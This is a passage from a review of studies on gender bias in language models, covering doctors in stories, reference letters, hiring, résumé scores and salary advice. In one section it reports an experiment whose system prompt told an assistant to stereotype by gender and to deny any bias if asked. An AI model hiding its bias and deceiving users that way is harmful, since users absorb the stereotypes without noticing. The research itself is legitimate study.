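Kaplan and colleagues found a clear gap in GPT-3.5, but they asked for letters for academic posts in general, so the newer result does not prove that the model improved. The newer result also covers only applicants whom the writer wants to recommend, not surgeons who failed.

### Stories about good and bad doctors

The stories that Menz and colleagues collected do include failing doctors. In their first experiment, they asked four models for 6,000 stories of 100 words about a doctor, a surgeon or a nurse, without describing the person. The table shows the percentage of characters the models called "she".

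| Profession | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 70B | US Census, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 50 | 84 | 68 | 79 | 39 |
| Surgeon | 36 | 80 | 64 | 59 | 18 |
| Nurse | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 88 |

All four models overstated the share of women in all three professions. This runs against the stereotype for doctors and surgeons but exaggerates it for nurses. Almost none of the nurses in the models' output were men, compared with about one in eight in the census.

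For the second experiment, Menz and colleagues requested another 43,200 stories, each time adding one of 36 words for personality or seniority. They might ask for a "humble" surgeon or a "trainee" doctor. The unflattering words produced the fewest women:

- "Arrogant", "impolite" and "unempathetic" each gave less than 12% women among doctors and surgeons in every model.
- "Incompetent" and "procrastinative" also gave less than 12%, except that GPT-4 reached 31% for doctors.
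- "Unimaginative" and "uninquisitive" gave less than 13%.
- "Angry" gave less than 25%, except for doctors in GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, where the figure was 43%.

GPT-4 normally wrote about four women surgeons for every man. When the surgeon was incompetent, it wrote at least seven men for every woman.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also wrote fewer women doctors and surgeons when the prompt included "senior", "chief" or "experienced" than when it included "junior", "trainee" or "inexperienced". Gemini Pro did this only for doctors, and GPT-4 showed no significant drop for either.

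The models seem to have matched pleasant words with women and unpleasant ones with men, as the women-are-wonderful effect would predict. Women were as rare among rude or dull doctors as among incompetent ones, and rudeness and dullness have little to do with skill, so the results for "incompetent" don't show that the models treat women as better at medicine. The models were also not copying real differences in personality. Menz and colleagues cite research in which women doctors scored higher than men on neuroticism and lower on openness, but the models made anxious, tense or angry doctors male more often and inquisitive, imaginative ones female more often.

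The models still wrote some unflattering women. In the stories about nurses, at least 92% of the nurses were women, whichever trait or level of seniority Menz and colleagues tested. If the models had learned never to write a woman who does her job badly, the bad nurses would probably have been men. Apparently an unpleasant trait changed the character's gender only in professions that the models didn't already link strongly with one gender.

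The seniority result fits an older stereotype that men are in charge. A reader of these stories would meet many capable women doctors, but the arrogant chief and the incompetent colleague would both tend to be men. Whether that favours women depends on the reader's conclusions, since a medical student might conclude both that women make good doctors and that men run the department.

The stories also differ from the referrals in what they measure. Menz and colleagues told the model that a surgeon was incompetent and looked at which gender it chose, whereas Sarsons knew the surgeon's gender and looked at what physicians concluded from a patient's death. Someone who pictures incompetent surgeons as men ought to be slower to conclude that a woman is incompetent after one bad operation, but the physicians were quicker to. A model might not be consistent either, and we can't tell from the stories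 whether it would be. To find out, a researcher could give a model the records of two surgeons, identical except for gender, add a patient's death to both and ask which surgeon should get the next patient.

### The default doctor in newer models

Menz and colleagues ran their experiments in December 2023 and January 2024, and the four models they tested are long out of date. Newer studies use other tasks, and in some of them the models portray the doctor as male.

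Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026), in *ProText*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts as journalism or humour in April 2025. When the original did not give a person's gender, the models often added one. They tended to use "he" for stereotypically male occupations such as doctor and "she" for stereotypically female ones such as nurse. For neutral terms such as "healthcare worker", they added "he" more often than "she". In an earlier experiment, which *Reinforcing intensive motherhood* attributes to Ghosh and Caliskan, ChatGPT also turned doctors into men and nurses into women when it had to replace neutral pronouns with "he" or "she".

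When OpenAI's GPT-4 invented doctors, it made most of them women, while its successor GPT-4o tended to use "he" when it edited someone else's text. The change of model may explain some of this difference, and so may the task, because writing a story requires creating a main character, while editing only requires choosing a pronoun. But models do not always favour women in fiction, since Kazemi and colleagues found that they shifted towards men in film scenes.

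The association of nurses with women is more stable. Kotek and colleagues found that models changed an explicit "he" or "she" less than 5% of the time, but the association can still override a pronoun in the text. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a model continued a story that began with "the nurse and his partner". Most continuations kept the nurse male, but a noticeable minority introduced a new main character, usually a man, and made the nurse a woman he meets through work.

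Image generators, which are separate systems, have a much stronger male default for doctors. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), all six generators compared drew every nurse as a woman, and five drew surgeons as men in 92% to 100% of pictures. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, two generators drew 82% of specialist doctors as men, compared with 47% in the English health service. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* reports that 68.5% of the anaesthesia and intensive care staff in generated pictures were men, rising to 90% for heads of department. A chatbot that writes a story about a woman surgeon may therefore illustrate it with a picture of a man.

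Bias towards patients is a different question. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* covers it, and *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer example.

### Who is the doctor after an operation?

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and asked them to estimate the chance that the man is the doctor. The median estimate was about 73% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude.

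These answers favour the man, but by less than workforce figures would. In the census figures that Menz and colleagues used, 61% of doctors are men and 88% of nurses are women. If one doctor and one nurse are picked at random and turn out to be a man and a woman, the chance that the man is the doctor is

(0.61 × 0.88) ÷ (0.61 × 0.88 + 0.39 × 0.12) ≈ 0.92

Both models therefore understated how much more likely the man is to be the doctor. GPT-4o's estimates were similar to those of the people who answered the same question in an experiment by Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2019).

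The model then learned that one of the two, the man or the woman, had recently performed surgery, and estimated the chances again. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the right answer:

new odds of being the doctor = old odds × (share of doctors who perform surgery ÷ share of nurses who do)

Suppose the man starts with a 70% chance of being the doctor, and 20% of doctors but 2% of nurses perform surgery. Learning that one of the two has operated multiplies that person's odds of being the doctor by ten, which raises the chance from 70% to 96% for the man and from 30% to 81% for the woman. Someone who accepts these figures should still think a man who has operated is more likely to be a doctor than a woman who has.

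Both people and the models followed the rule quite closely. But when Cao and colleagues asked people directly about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, 93% answered that the two were equally likely to be doctors. Participants then rated the judgment of "Person X", who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how fair, just, accurate and intelligent the judgment was, their average rating was 2.3. GPT-4o and Claude answered "equally likely" every time and rated Person X's judgment even lower, at 1.8 and 1.0 respectively.

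In another experiment, the models first estimated whether a man or a woman was a pilot or a flight attendant. They still rated Person X harshly later in the same conversation. Vitali and Banaji call this Bayesian hypocrisy, because the models used gender in their own estimates and then condemned someone else for doing the same. When Claude could share up to 30 cents, it gave Person X nothing and gave 15 cents to someone who thought the two equally likely. GPT-4o gave both people about the same amount.

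The charge of hypocrisy fits people better than it fits the models. People thought that some nurses perform surgery, so gender could still affect how likely it was that someone who had performed surgery was a doctor. In at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses do. If so, anyone who has performed surgery is certainly a doctor, which makes "equally likely" correct and Person X wrong. In nearly all their answers, the models also put the share of flight attendants who talk to air traffic control at zero. The low marks they gave Person X for accuracy therefore follow from their own estimates.

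The scores the models gave for fairness are harder to defend. Claude gave Person X the lowest possible score for fairness and justice in all 840 trials, treating a mistaken estimate as a serious moral failing. Vitali and Banaji acknowledge that a judge might reasonably suspect Person X of prejudice. But people's judgements varied with the job. They were milder when Person X thought that a man pouring concrete was more likely to be a construction worker than a woman doing the same, while the models condemned Person X for that too.

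## How do models describe successful women and men at work?

Outside medicine, people write much of what they say about success at work in performance reviews. Kieran Snyder collected 248 of them for Fortune (2014). Criticism of the employee's personality, such as advice to watch their tone, appeared in 71 of 94 critical reviews of women but only two of 83 critical reviews of men. The manager's gender made no difference. Snyder gathered the reviews personally, so they may not be typical. However, according to Fortune (2024), Textio, which sells writing software to personnel departments, found a similar pattern in more than 23,000 reviews from 250 US workplaces. Managers had called nearly a third of the women "opinionated", but only 4% of the men.

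Managers also seem to credit women and men for different things. Business Insider's *Stanford researchers analyzed the language in 125 performance reviews* reports that in a technology company, women's reviews mentioned team accomplishments 2.39 times as often as men's. Men were more than three times as likely to get feedback about a business result, and they got nearly twice as much feedback about their technical expertise. This fits Heilman and Haynes's finding that women get less credit for joint work, although the women in this company may have worked in teams more often.

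Changing the words may not be enough to make reviews fair. Wynn and Carian (2025), in *High-Hanging Fruit*, studied a professional services firm whose managers had reduced biased wording. Communal behaviour was still linked to higher ratings for men but not for women. The evidence on agentic behaviour, such as taking charge, is mixed. Research that Nittle (2021) describes in *The Language of Gender Bias in Performance Reviews* suggests that taking charge improves men's reviews more than women's, but Della Giusta, Jaworska and colleagues (2026), in *Gender stereotypes, language and performance*, found that agentic language in a review benefits women more, especially women who outperform. If a model wrote equally agentic reviews for everyone, women and men might still not benefit equally.

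*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which reference letters for academic jobs showed the same split between communal and agentic words as the older medical letters. In that research, agentic language also made a candidate seem more hirable. In another study the paper cites, women were half as likely as men to receive an "excellent" letter.

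### Letters by models from 2023

Wan and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT and Alpaca, an open model, repeated this pattern. They first had ChatGPT write 120 letters based on little more than a name, gender, age and occupation. It described Kelly as a "well-liked member" of the academic community in one letter and Joseph as a "natural leader" in another. The differences across this small sample were modest. The odds of an agentic word were 1.18 times as high for men as for women, and the odds of a communal word were 0.91 times as high.

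The main experiment gave both models biographies based on Wikipedia, with names and genders swapped, and produced 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca. A classifier then labelled each sentence as agentic or communal. Men's letters had a larger share of agentic sentences, with *t* statistics of 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca. Those numbers look enormous, but *t* grows with the number of letters. With *n* letters for each gender, the size of the difference is roughly

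difference in standard deviations = *t* × √(2 ÷ *n*)

If half of ChatGPT's letters were about women, the difference in agentic language between letters about men and women would be 10.47 × √(2 ÷ 3,014), or about 0.27 standard deviations. For Alpaca it is 0.26. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen letter about a man would be more agentic than one about a woman roughly 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

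Wan and colleagues also claim that the models amplified the bias when they invented details. The researchers picked out sentences that the biography did not support and found that, in women's letters, these were less agentic than the letter as a whole. For men, they tested only whether the invented sentences were *more* agentic, and got a *p*-value of 1.00 for both models. A one-sided *p*-value that high means that the invented sentences were clearly less agentic for men too. Amplification would require a bigger drop for women than for men, which these tests did not measure.

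Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, gave GPT-3.5 even less information. In two preregistered studies, they requested letters for 100 men's and 100 women's names, using six one-sentence prompts that stated only the name and the letter's purpose. They then counted how often the letters used words from lists based on research on letters written by people.

| Purpose of the letter | Agentic words | Communal words |
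|---|---|---|
| Research position | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Early career award | more for men | no clear difference |
| Kind colleague award | more for men | more for women |
| Research position in Colorado | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Award for an outstanding biological scientist | more for women | more for women |
| Award for a hardworking and compassionate colleague | more for women | more for women |

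The familiar contrast between assertive men and warm women appeared in full on these two measures for only one of the six prompts. The difference in agentic words was reversed for the two longer award prompts, and Kaplan and colleagues could not explain why.

The third study requested 100 letters for "James" and 100 for "Mary", all for the early career award, bringing the total to 1,400. Mary's letters contained more agentic words than James's, although letters for women's names in general had contained fewer on the same prompt. A single pair of names can therefore give the opposite result from a hundred pairs. This is a reason for caution about ChatGPT-5.0's letters for surgeons, because Mao and colleagues compared only Hannah with Eric, and Alex with Alex.

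The most consistent difference was in "clout", a score for how authoritative the writer sounds, which was higher in women's letters on five of the six prompts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model took a paternalistic tone towards women. But the clout formula includes social words, which were also more common in women's letters on five prompts, so the higher clout scores may partly reflect those words.

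### The language agency benchmark

Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, built a more accurate classifier for agentic and communal language. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite sentences from biographies in an agentic and a communal version, and people checked the labels. The new classifier labelled 92% of test sentences correctly, compared with 66% for the classifier from the 2023 study and 47% for matching words against lists. The comparison slightly favours the new classifier, because only it had trained on sentences of this kind. Even so, the 2023 results depend on a rather unreliable classifier.

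The benchmark consists of 5,400 prompts for biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters. Each prompt gives the person's name, race, gender and occupation or department, but no achievements. Wan and Chang gave the prompts to GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each text, they subtracted the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. The table shows the men's average minus the women's, so a positive number means the texts about men were more agentic.

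| Type of text | Existing texts | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10.1 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Reviews of professors | 1.9 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Reference letters | 4.6 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 |

Every sentence is counted as either agentic or communal, so a gap of 10 means that texts about men had about five more agentic sentences in every hundred than texts about women, or one more in every twenty. In reviews written by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, the language used for Black women was the least agentic of any group.

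Wan and Chang conclude that models show more gender bias than people do, but only the professor reviews clearly support this. The human-written biographies had a larger gap than those by two of the three models. The existing reference letters were written by models from full biographies in the 2023 study, because Wan and Chang could not find a large public collection of human letters. That row therefore compares models given a lot of information about the person with models given almost none, and the gap was about half as large with more information. The two sets of letters also used different models and names, but the smaller gap is what Heilman's theory would predict if it applied to models.

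All three studies found that models of this period described women in more communal terms, at least for some prompts. Their results on agency differ, possibly because they measured it differently. Both classifiers labelled every sentence as either agentic or communal, so an extra sentence about a woman's kindness would lower her agency score even if the letter listed the same achievements. Kaplan and colleagues counted agentic and communal words separately and found no consistent gender difference in the agentic ones. The models probably added warmth to women's letters more consistently than they left out achievements.

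Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 letter experiments on a leading model from 2026. The nearest evidence is a test of Llama 3.3, which was part of a larger experiment, and the letters for surgeons, in which ChatGPT-5.0 used agentic and communal words about equally for women and men.

### An assistant told to stereotype

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, tested whether people who write with a biased assistant pick up its bias. An earlier study had found no effect, perhaps because its assistant wasn't biased, so Hossain and colleagues instructed theirs to stereotype. Their results show how such an assistant can affect people's writing, but they aren't evidence that ordinary assistants are this biased.

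Both versions of the assistant ran on Llama 3.3 70B and differed only in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The biased version's prompt told it to believe that men are naturally driven, ambitious and suited to leadership, and that women are warm, supportive and suited to collaborative roles. The prompt also told it to suggest stereotypical jobs for each gender and to deny any bias if asked. The neutral version's prompt told it to avoid bias and suggest careers based only on experience, skills and interests.

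The task was to write a career plan for a new graduate, covering a suitable job and the graduate's strengths, preferred way of working and possible challenges. Each of the four biographies had a woman's and a man's version and included two agentic and two communal experiences. In one, the graduate won a hackathon, helped rural women gain confidence in English, ran a pitch competition and held weekly wellness sessions. Each version of the assistant first wrote 800 plans alone, half about women and half about men. Then 123 students each wrote one plan in a laboratory, with the neutral assistant, the biased assistant or no assistant.

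The agency scores in the table are the share of sentences that Wan and Chang's classifier labelled agentic. The stereotype rate is the share of plans that recommended a job in which more than 60% of US workers are the same gender as the graduate.

| Who wrote the plans | Agency, men | Agency, women | Gap | Stereotype rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 | 0.351 |
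| Biased assistant | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 | 0.740 |
| Students without an assistant | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 0.450 |
| Students with the neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 0.390 |
| Students with the biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 0.714 |

The neutral assistant recommended male-dominated jobs to 67.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women, and female-dominated jobs to only 2.8% of the women. Its rate of 0.351 is the average of the 67.5% for men and the 2.8% for women, so nearly all the recommendations counted as stereotypical went to men. The rate does not mean that the assistant stereotyped a third of the graduates, because it recommended male-dominated jobs to men and women equally often. Biographies that mention circuit design and app development may partly explain why it recommended these jobs so often.

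The biased assistant recommended female-dominated jobs to 93.5% of the women. Although its instructions called for recommending male-dominated jobs to men, it did so for only 54.5% of them, a smaller share than the neutral assistant did. Perhaps it instead recommended jobs such as management consultant, which count as neutral because about 41% of US consultants are women.

The agency gap came almost entirely from the plans about women. Their agency score was 51% lower with the biased prompt than with the neutral one, while the score for plans about men barely changed. Hossain and colleagues call this suppression of female agency, though the lower score could come from added warmth as well as from missing achievements. Either would make the plan sound less like one for a future leader.

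Students who used the biased assistant wrote plans with a gender gap in agentic language about 70% as large as the gap in the assistant's own plans. But students without an assistant also wrote less agentically about women, so the assistant added about 0.125, a little over a third of its own gap. Again, the change was in the plans about women. Among students with the biased assistant, 70% of these plans recommended a female-dominated job, compared with 15% among students with the neutral assistant. Some of the job categories are odd. "Politician" counts as female-dominated because Hossain and colleagues matched it to managers of social and community services.

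None of the 42 students with the biased assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions. They also rated its influence on their choice of career slightly lower than students with the neutral assistant did. Hossain and colleagues take this as a sign that students can absorb stereotypes without knowing it. Some students may simply have kept the assistant's sentences, since they were allowed to have it draft the plan and then edit the result. The experiment doesn't show whether they would write differently about women after they stopped using the assistant.

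Hossain and colleagues also suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce people's own stereotyping, because students who used it had the lowest stereotype rate. But those students recommended a stereotypical job in 16 of 41 plans, compared with 18 of 40 among students without an assistant, and a difference that small could easily be chance. It reverses slightly if the threshold for calling a job male- or female-dominated is 55% of workers instead of 60%.

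### Characters with assigned personalities

Users often tell a model what kind of person to write about, and this can affect the text more than the person's gender does. For *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5 nano, write 23,400 short texts in the role of a worker in India, such as a teacher writing a lesson plan. Most prompts specified a gender and a personality. The researchers measured whether the most strongly gendered sentence in each text was closer in meaning to words like "ambitious" and "assertive" or to words like "nurturing" and "cooperative".

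Compared with prompts that left the gender open, male roles made the wording more male-coded and female roles made it more female-coded. Several personality traits had larger effects than gender. Manipulative and callous personalities made the wording more male-coded, which Kumar and colleagues describe as an increase in stereotyping. But agreeableness, honesty and conscientiousness also made it more male-coded, and it is hard to see how all these traits express the same stereotype. Male-coded wording for a female character also goes against the stereotype.

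Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, counted the male and female words in about 148,000 children's stories. When the prompt did not mention a trait, four of the five models wrote mostly about male characters. For GPT-4o, the male share was 43 percentage points larger than the female share (about 72% to 28%). Those four models wrote more female characters when the prompt mentioned traits that psychologists class as feminine, such as empathy, and more male characters when it mentioned masculine traits, such as assertiveness. The study measured the gender of the characters, so it can't show whether the models describe an assertive woman differently from an assertive man.

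### Does the user's own wording matter?

So far, "gender" has meant the gender of the person described in the text. A model could describe women and men identically and still write better or worse text for women who use it than for men.

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One used features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other was more direct and used "I". They then sent both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model.

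Requests in the style more common among women got less formal replies for all three kinds of document, and these replies tended to use simpler words, most consistently in emails. According to the abstract, the replies were also shorter, but this was true only in some cases. Adding a woman's or man's name as a sign-off had no effect, so a standard test that swaps names would have missed the difference.

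It is less clear that anyone was worse off, because plain language is often an advantage in an email and the replies were equally polite. In one example, a request beginning "Let's compose an email together" got a chatty introduction before the draft, while the direct request got only the email. If the scores covered whole replies, some of the informality may have been in such introductions, which the recipient would never see.

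The rewritten requests were also full of features that are uncommon in practice. In the collection from which Van Koevering and Field took the requests, about 5% of prompts in full sentences contained a hedge such as "maybe", and fewer than 1% contained a tag question such as "isn't it?". The effect would therefore probably be smaller for most women's requests. The four models were also already old when the study appeared in August 2026.

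Newer models may respond to subtle cues as well. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) examines the feedback that six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave on students' essays. Implicit signs of gender changed the feedback more than explicit statements did. The clearest examples come from two older models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, which gave more abstract and academic feedback when the cues were male.

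In programming, where correctness is easier to check, the user's style seems to matter less. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) compares code that women and men produced with a model's help. The women hedged more in their prompts and the men were more direct, but their programs were about equally correct and showed no consistent difference in quality.

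## Do models rate women or men as more capable professionals and managers?

Recent models usually favour women slightly when they score job applicants with identical CVs or choose between them. But most models suggest higher pay for men. Some hiring studies seem to contradict the finding that models favour women, and much of the disagreement may come from differences in the information the model is given and how it has to answer.

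### Mr X or Ms X?

*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) tested six small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, on 332,044 job adverts from an Indian government website. For each advert, the model had to choose which of two applicants to call for an interview. It saw no CVs and was told only that "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" had the same skills and background.

In their abstract, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi write that most models tend to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs. The claim about most models does not match their main results, in which three models chose men more often and three chose women more often. When they listed Ms X first, four of the models chose women considerably more often. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to Ms X.

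| Model | Mr X listed first | Ms X listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1.4 | 99.9 | 50.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3 | 79.6 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2 | 99.5 | 86.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3 | 99.2 | 93.3 |

Ministral chose whoever came first, which is why it looks extremely biased against women in the first column. Averaged over both orders, two models favoured men, three favoured women and Ministral favoured neither.

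The claim about better-paid jobs has more support, though that support depends on an adjustment. In their original answers, only three of the six models chose women for lower-paid jobs. But it is hard to compare a model that chooses women for 1% of jobs with one that chooses them for 87%. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi therefore adjusted the cut-off for each model's probability of "Ms." until every model chose women for half of the adverts. Five of the six then chose women for lower-paid jobs. The pay gap was about 9% for Granite and Llama 3.1, 13% for Qwen, roughly 50% for Gemma and more for Ministral. Llama 3 chose women for jobs that paid about 16% more.

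In Llama 3.1, the pay gap came from the types of job the model chose women and men for. It chose women for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. When the researchers compared adverts for the same occupation in the same state, with similar requirements and contracts, the gap disappeared. Llama 3.1 was also more likely to choose a man if the advert mentioned supervising people, and a woman if it mentioned motivating or mentoring them.

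Changing the prompt easily shifted even this model's fairly balanced 41%. When the prompt gave the model an imaginative, open personality, it chose women for 95% of jobs. When the prompt made it selfish and distrustful, it refused to choose for 64% of the adverts and chose women for only 11% of the rest.

### Comparing full CVs

When the 22 models in Rozado's study compared a woman's full CV with a man's, they chose the woman 56.9% of the time. Every model favoured women. Taken together, the models also favoured women in each of the 70 professions, although the preference was not statistically significant for carpenters.

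To see how often a name changed the outcome, recall that each pair of CVs appeared twice, with the names swapped. A model that chose the same CV both times chose one woman and one man. The women's share can therefore exceed half only if the woman's name wins both times more often than the man's name does:

women's share = 50% + (% of pairs the woman won twice − % of pairs the man won twice) ÷ 2

A share of 56.9% makes the difference in brackets 13.8 percentage points, so swapping the names changed which CV won in at least 13.8% of pairs, or about one in seven. The CVs in each pair were similar in quality, as they might be on a real shortlist. A name would probably matter less if one applicant were clearly stronger.

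Two models that favoured women in Rozado's study favoured men in *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025). When asked to rank a man's and a woman's résumé, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put the man first about 89% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 63% of the time. But *FAIRE* used different original résumés for the man and the woman, so the rankings may partly reflect which résumé was better. Rozado's result is more reliable on this point because each CV appeared under both a man's and a woman's name.

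### Judging one applicant at a time

The preference for women nearly disappeared when Rozado's models scored each CV alone, but other researchers have found a gender gap using this method. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 real résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models score them, in Japanese, for jobs at fictional Japanese companies. Each résumé appeared under 12 women's names and 12 men's names.

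Women scored on average 0.162 points higher than men on a scale from 1 to 10. The models could give only whole numbers, so a gap of this size would arise if, for example, the woman scored one point higher in 16 of every 100 comparisons and tied in the other 84. According to the abstract, all five models showed a significant preference for women, but in the results the gap for Llama 3.3 70B was not statistically significant. GPT-4o had the largest gap, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Women scored higher for all four jobs in the study, including finance manager.

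A yes-or-no decision is closer to what an automated screening system does. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had models decide whether to advance one applicant at a time for about 6,000 entry-level US jobs. Of the 13 models they tested for gender bias, only GPT-3.5, the one model from 2023, favoured men, advancing them 1.92 percentage points more often than women with the same profile. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap.

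Most of these decisions did not depend on gender. GPT-3.5 treated the man and the woman differently in 2,577 of 48,048 pairs, or 5.4%. It advanced only the man in 1,750 of those pairs and only the woman in 827. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap of any model, a net advantage for women of about six applicants per hundred.

### Do models think women are better managers?

Guey and colleagues report that all ten models in BiasLab favoured female managers, which makes the models' answers sound more positive about women than they were. For example, GPT-5.2 strongly disagreed every time that male managers tend to be more effective, for a score of −2.00. It disagreed less strongly that female managers tend to be more effective, for a score of 0.98 after the researchers flipped the sign. The two scores average −0.51, which counts as a preference for women even though the model rejected both claims.

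On average, nine of the ten models rejected both the claim that men are better managers and the claim that women are, but they rejected the claim about men more strongly. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which rejected the claim about men and was almost evenly divided on the claim about women. Guey and colleagues describe it as rejecting both, which is the reverse of what their scoring implies. The model's published overall score of −0.39 also seems to be a mistake, since its scores for the two claims average −0.62, which would be the largest lean towards women of any model.

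How a model responds to a general claim about managers is also a poor guide to how it will treat an individual. Someone who thinks it is sexist to call men better managers might still give a particular man the job. The higher scores for women applying to be finance managers in Japan are more direct evidence, but they cover only one type of management job.

### Rated higher but paid less

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven models three questions about 120 real résumés, changing only the names or pronouns. The study grew out of a 2024 thesis and covers models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its results describe an earlier generation of models.

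For the first question, the models rated how qualified each applicant was on a scale from 1 to 10. Nearly all the models rated women higher than men, especially when pronouns indicated the applicant's gender. Applicants with "they/them" pronouns generally got the highest ratings.

The second question was whether to hire the applicant, given that places were limited. Across all models, women were about 14% more likely than men to get the job. Results for non-binary applicants showed no consistent pattern, even though the models had rated them the best qualified.

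The third question was how much to pay someone the company was excited to hire. Five of the seven models, all except GPT-4 and Gemini, offered women less on average. The gap was under three cents on the dollar across all industries combined. The largest gap in a single industry was 11 cents, when Mistral set pay for consultants.

Gerszberg and colleagues asked each of the three questions in a new conversation, so the models were not offering women less pay to make up for having hired more of them. An employer who tested only the first two questions would conclude that these models favoured women, and would miss the lower pay.

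Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar pay gap in a much larger experiment. They made women's and men's versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same in both. Five models estimated a salary for each version in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior personnel expert trained in fairness. The average salary was higher for the men's versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

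But the versions differed in more than gender. A woman might be an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the man was a "technical" professional and "technical lead". A recruiter could reasonably expect those two people to earn different salaries. The researchers therefore took 300 of the résumés and tried every combination of name and wording with four of the models. A man's name, title and pronouns alone raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models. They clearly raised the senior expert's estimate only in Llama, by 2.0%. The male-coded wording raised both estimates in all four models, by 1.0% to 2.9%. Changing only the names would therefore have produced a smaller gap, and probably none in GPT-4o-mini.

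### Advice to the applicant

The largest gaps appear when a model advises someone negotiating their own salary. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four fairly recent models what salary a candidate should aim for. The candidates differed only in name and pronouns. All four models suggested a higher target for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594.

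The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. They gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and company shares and help with relocation higher priority for men, although the prompts mentioned no children or personal preferences. Born and colleagues point out that the terms favoured for men can lead to promotion and wealth. A model's advice could therefore hold back a woman's career even if the model rates her as highly as a man.

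Several models appear in more than one of the recent studies, which makes the split between ability and pay easier to see:

| Model | Résumé scores in Japan | Decisions on single US applicants | Salary advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | women higher | not tested | men higher |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | women higher | no clear gap | men higher |
| GPT-5.4-mini | not tested | no clear gap | men higher |
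| Llama 3.3 70B | no clear gap | women favoured | men higher |

All of these models favoured men when suggesting a salary, but none did when judging an application. The studies used different jobs and prompts, so the table alone cannot prove that the type of question caused the difference. But the older models in Gerszberg and colleagues' study showed the same split on the same résumés. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) also tested salary advice, for junior and senior specialists in Denver. According to Keita and colleagues, it found the most bias in that advice and almost none in answers to standard benchmark questions.

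One possible explanation is that a model treats a question about ability as a judgement and a question about pay as a prediction. Women earn less than men on average, so a model that has learned this might predict a lower salary for a woman it rates as excellent. It might also predict that employers will resist a woman who asks for more, as role congruity theory would suggest. These experiments don't test either idea directly. The first has slight support, because the gap usually widened when Keita and colleagues told models to estimate a salary from the name alone. But they acknowledge that this instruction comes close to telling a model to use gender.

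There is less evidence on promotion. When the models in Keita and colleagues' study listed suitable jobs for each résumé, they suggested managerial titles only slightly more often for the men's versions. None of these experiments tested which employee a model would promote or which founder's company it would expect to succeed.

### Which differences between the studies matter?

The studies differ in at least eight ways that could affect the result. Researchers have tested most of these differences directly, though not always well enough to settle whether they matter.

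| Difference | Direct test? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing CVs or scoring them one at a time | yes | the preference for women nearly vanished with single scores |
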